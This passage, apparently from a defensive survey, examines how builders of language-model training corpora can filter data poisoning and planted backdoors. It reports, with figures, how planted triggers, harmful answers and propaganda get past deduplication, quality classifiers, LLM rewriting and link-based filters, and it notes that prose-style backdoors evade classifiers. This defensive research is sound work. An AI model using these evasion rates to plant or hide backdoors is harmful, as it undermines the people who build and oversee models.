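Deduplication already removes the crudest campaigns, in which someone posts the same page many times. How well it works depends on which pages the builder compares. FineWeb's builders removed duplicates within each Common Crawl release but not between releases. Li, Haider and colleagues collected 118 million state media articles, and removing duplicates across all releases would leave 58 million. A planted page that stays online can enter a corpus like FineWeb again with every release. If the same 25 pages got in from each of ten releases, they would supply 250 documents, though copies may affect a model less than 250 different texts would.

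Bergmanis and colleagues also marked a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had already occurred, and marked the whole document if more than half of its paragraphs were duplicates. Comparing paragraphs can catch a comment pasted under a hundred different articles. Their English data was too large for this method, so they relied on the deduplication that the builders of the source collections had done.

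These methods can't recognize a claim that someone has reworded or translated. To find such campaigns, a builder would have to look for other things the pages have in common. Waight and colleagues, for example, compared web pages with known scripts and found many copies outside official domains, which a blocklist would miss. But their method requires a collection of the propaganda to compare against.

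Hosting and timing can also reveal a campaign. The Pravda site for the United States published an article about every 50 seconds, but news agencies also publish very quickly, so speed alone is weak evidence. Ostendorff's description suggests that training pipelines don't use these signals, and there seems to be no published test of them on a training corpus.

Planted examples have to push a model in the same direction, so they must share something detectable. *TraceGuard* (2026) applies this idea to captioned images. It ranks the examples by several features, looks for patterns that the suspicious ones share, and decides how much to remove without being given the proportion of planted data. It suppressed a variety of attacks across 19 test configurations and kept more clean data than some rival methods. But it also removes harmless examples from collections that contain no planted ones, and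 attackers who adapt to it remain a problem.

### Classifiers that judge the text

A quality classifier is trained to recognize good writing, so it can't be relied on to filter out well-written false claims. In an example from Graf and colleagues, a page with a planted comment claiming that there is no gravity in Australia scored about 0.003 on Dolma 3's quality classifier, roughly 300 times the cut-off for its topic.

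Tools designed to find planted text can miss most of it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text, and a language model that judged the quality of each example, on 5,040 clean mathematical examples mixed with 100 planted ones. Each method flagged about 2% of the data, roughly the share that was planted. Most versions found none of the planted examples. The best scored 0.378 on F1, which combines the share of planted examples found with the share of flagged examples that were planted. Since it flagged about as many examples as were planted, it found roughly 38 of the 100.

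That test was also much easier in that one example in 51 was planted, whereas 250 documents in Dolma 3's 9.7 billion would be one in 39 million. *GradSentry* (2026) notes that many methods find planted examples by comparing examples with one another, which depends on having enough of each kind. It proposes judging each example separately by the change it would make to a model's final layer, but this would probably take a lot of computation for billions of documents. Both papers concern fine-tuning data, which is much smaller than a pretraining corpus.

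Hu and colleagues found that ordinary-looking prose planted their backdoor more effectively than conspicuously formatted text, which they see as a further problem for classifiers. Souly and colleagues also mention an experiment in which Bouaziz and colleagues taught a model a response to a particular prompt without putting either the prompt or the response in the training data, so a search for the trigger would find nothing. Of the 2026 work discussed here, only Graf and colleagues tested filters on a text pretraining corpus containing deliberately planted documents. They tested existing filters and rewriting.

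### Handling comments separately

Because existing filters judge whole pages, Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction programs separate comments from the article above them. A corpus builder could then delete the comments or apply stricter rules to them.

This may be easier than it sounds, because about 85% of the pages with comments in their data use WordPress. How well it protects the corpus depends on the size of the campaign. At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13%, an attacker who tries a million pages would plant text on about 1,300 pages in the corpus. If the extraction program removed all WordPress comments, about 190 would remain, fewer than the 250 that worked for Souly and colleagues. But for the earlier hypothetical attacker, who comments on every possible page in a release, about 400,000 of 2.7 million pages would remain.

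Deleting everything that users write would also cost a builder good text, such as the Reddit explanations that DCLM's classifier learned from.

Graf and colleagues' second proposal is to be cautious with pages that accept comments from people without accounts. The corpus builder could flag these pages or sample them less often. By Graf and colleagues' counts, they make up only about 0.8% of all crawled pages, so even excluding them all would remove little data. An attacker could still register accounts and post on pages that require them.

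They also propose comparing snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treating the page as riskier if new user comments have appeared. Common Crawl's old releases make this possible for any page that the crawler visited before the comment went up. Dolma 3 does the opposite and keeps the latest of several near-copies. The comparison doesn't distinguish honest comments from planted ones, so deleting all late additions would remove both. Losing the honest comments is more acceptable in a training corpus than in a search engine, whose users often want the latest discussion.

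Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, and moderating repetitive comments. Many have their own reason to do this because comment spam annoys their readers. Graf and colleagues did not test any of these proposals.

### Rewriting as a filter

Builders can also destroy planted material by having a language model rewrite web pages, though in Graf and colleagues' test the effect varied widely between kinds of text. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased pages that had already passed all the filters, in paragraphs of up to 225 words in the style of Wikipedia.

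| What they planted | Pages on which it survived |
|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repetition of the user's text | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer: the trigger | 6.7% |
| The same: the content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore works against a backdoor mainly by removing the strange strings, including the trigger. At a survival rate of 1.2%, a seeder who needed 250 documents with random characters to survive would have to get about 21,000 past the other filters first. The rate is uncertain because only three of 257 pages survived. A backdoor written in ordinary prose, like the one that worked best for Hu and colleagues, would probably survive more often, but this test did not include one.

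Losing a third of the planted claims may not help the builder much, because honest claims on the same subject would presumably disappear at a similar rate, leaving the planted share of the topic unchanged. The loss of formatting may help a little. Only about a third of the pages kept their question-and-answer layout, and in Graf and colleagues' larger models, passages without labels for the question and answer had almost no effect after post-training.

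A builder also has to discard the original pages. If the corpus contains both versions, the planted strings are still in it.

### Reusing the signals that search engines rank by

A corpus builder could require a minimum link score before admitting a site, but some scores suit this purpose better than others. *BUbiNG* (2016), a paper about a web crawler, ranked the hosts in three large crawls. Nearly all the top hosts by number of incoming links were spam or service sites, and PageRank did only somewhat better. Harmonic centrality, the score that Common Crawl uses, brought up sites that people might want to read.

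Such a rule would keep out a seeder's new website that nobody links to. It would not keep out comments on popular sites, and it might admit Pravda pages, since many other websites link to them. A hand-checked starting list, as in TrustRank, would be safer than a score that treats all sites alike. But reliable sites can carry planted text too. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

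Apart from security, builders have little to gain from link scores. When Li and colleagues tried a PageRank filter for DCLM, their models got worse whichever fifth of the PageRank range they kept. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) used a close relative of PageRank to choose training text, and their model scored 39.6 on average, compared with 39.8 for random selection. A builder worried about seeding might accept such a small loss.

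The larger loss would be the knowledge on obscure sites. Badoni and colleagues found that text from hosts on the edge of the web's link network improved scores on scientific and factual questions from 34.2 to 35.4. Their best selection by link position took half its text from central hosts and half from the edge, and averaged 41.4. Combining this with a quality classifier raised the average to 43.8, compared with 42.3 for the classifier alone. A builder who follows this recipe will therefore collect text from the part of the web where a seeder's new site would be. Badoni and colleagues did not test whether that makes seeding easier.

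Ostendorff's results suggest a less drastic way to use information about sites. Across ten classifiers, roughly half of the variation in quality scores was between hosts, and the scores of three pages from a host helped predict the rest (a correlation of 0.53). A corpus builder could therefore check a few pages from each site and investigate suspicious sites further. But a site that is part of a propaganda campaign can also publish consistently well-written text.

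Instead of excluding distrusted sites, a builder could sample them less often. With a weight of 0.1, each document has a one-in-ten chance of entering the training mixture, so about 4,000 of 40,000 planted pages would still get in. Getting below 250 would take a weight of about 0.6% or less, which is practically exclusion. Weighting therefore does little against a backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents.

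Giving planted pages less weight does more against an effect that depends on their share of the text. In the carmaker example, where 250 planted pages competed with 2,000 honest ones, a weight of 0.1 would cut the planted share from 11% to 1.2%. If the effect depends on the amount of planted text instead, as Graf and colleagues' brand experiment suggested, weighting can still help unless the seeder has planted far more than necessary. In the largest model in that experiment, a tenfold reduction from the highest planting rate hardly changed the shift. Hu and colleagues also mention giving less weight to anonymous text, but they did not test it.

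### What does a wrong removal cost?

When a search engine wrongly demotes an honest shop, the owner loses customers and searchers lose a page they wanted. A corpus builder who wrongly drops the shop's page loses one document among billions, and the owner will probably never know.

The builder can therefore accept many more false alarms than a search engine can. A detector that found all 250 planted documents in a corpus of 9.7 billion but also flagged 1% of the legitimate ones would flag 97 million legitimate documents, about 390,000 for every planted one. A search engine could not demote pages on that basis, but a corpus builder could delete every flagged document and still have 9.6 billion. Builders already discard far more than this to improve quality. Li and colleagues, for example, kept only a tenth of their pages.

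The argument works well against backdoors but less well against belief shifts, because honest pages on the subject weaken the planted claim. In the example of 250 planted and 2,000 honest pages, a filter that removes 95% of the planted pages and no honest ones reduces the planted share from 11% to 0.6%. If it also removes 90% of the honest pages because they discuss the same subject, the share is still about 6%. Bergmanis and colleagues ran this risk by deleting whole subjects. An honest Russian-language history of the war in Ukraine would probably have been grouped with the propaganda. The filter may have created a data void in the corpus, where any planted text that got through would have little competition.

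Wrong removals also matter more in languages with little text online. Data from Li, Haider and colleagues show how much of each language's text a blocklist of state media would remove from FineWeb's multilingual corpus.

| Language | Lost if the list covers all state media | Lost if it covers only government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
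| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |

(The last column is the product of two shares they report.) For Māori and Scottish Gaelic, a careless list would remove independent public broadcasters but no propaganda from government-controlled outlets. For Uyghur, even a careful list would remove a tenth of the pages, so the builder has to choose between a model that learns less Uyghur and one that learns much of it from controlled media.

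Ostendorff found that classifiers trained on English text also score other languages inconsistently. DCLM's classifier gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005, so the typical non-English site would pass DCLM's cut-off of about 0.018 and the typical English one would fail. One of the classifiers in the Nemotron-CC family leaned the other way, with medians of 0.37 for non-English hosts and 0.49 for English ones. This matters little for DCLM itself, which is an English corpus, but the same cut-off applied to many languages would remove almost nothing in some of them.

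Small languages may also need the most protection. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker can more easily saturate a language with little text online. Tilde's corpus contained only about 10 million tokens of Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia, not counting repeats. The documents in the 250-document backdoor total 420,000 tokens, which would make up about 4% of that Latgalian text but only 0.0001% of the English text. To balance the languages, Tilde also repeated much of the text in smaller ones, Latgalian more than twice, so any planted text would be repeated too.

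However, 10 million tokens is only about a hundred books' worth of text. A few people who read Latgalian could check the sources by hand, which nobody could do for English. Strict automatic filters for the large languages and human review for the small ones would suit these different workloads better than one rule for all.

### The defender moves last

A search engine has to rank a page soon after it appears, but a corpus builder may select text months or years after the seeder chose the words and the sites. The builder could, for example, use today's list of Pravda sites to filter out pages that a crawler archived before anyone had identified those sites.

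DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl before training. It thinks smaller developers and those who release open models have the most to gain, because they rely more on public data and are less likely to have strict quality controls. One shared audit could serve many of them. But open projects often publish their filters too, so seeders can test their pages against them in advance.

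The advantage ends when training begins, because deleting a planted document afterwards doesn't undo what the model learned from it. Hu and colleagues argue that because nobody can guarantee clean data, developers of agents should also check what the agents do. Developers can run agents in isolated environments with few permissions and require human approval for risky commands. These checks can catch a dangerous command even if nobody knows the trigger. They don't protect against a belief shift, because a monitor wouldn't normally stop a chatbot from recommending one carmaker over another.
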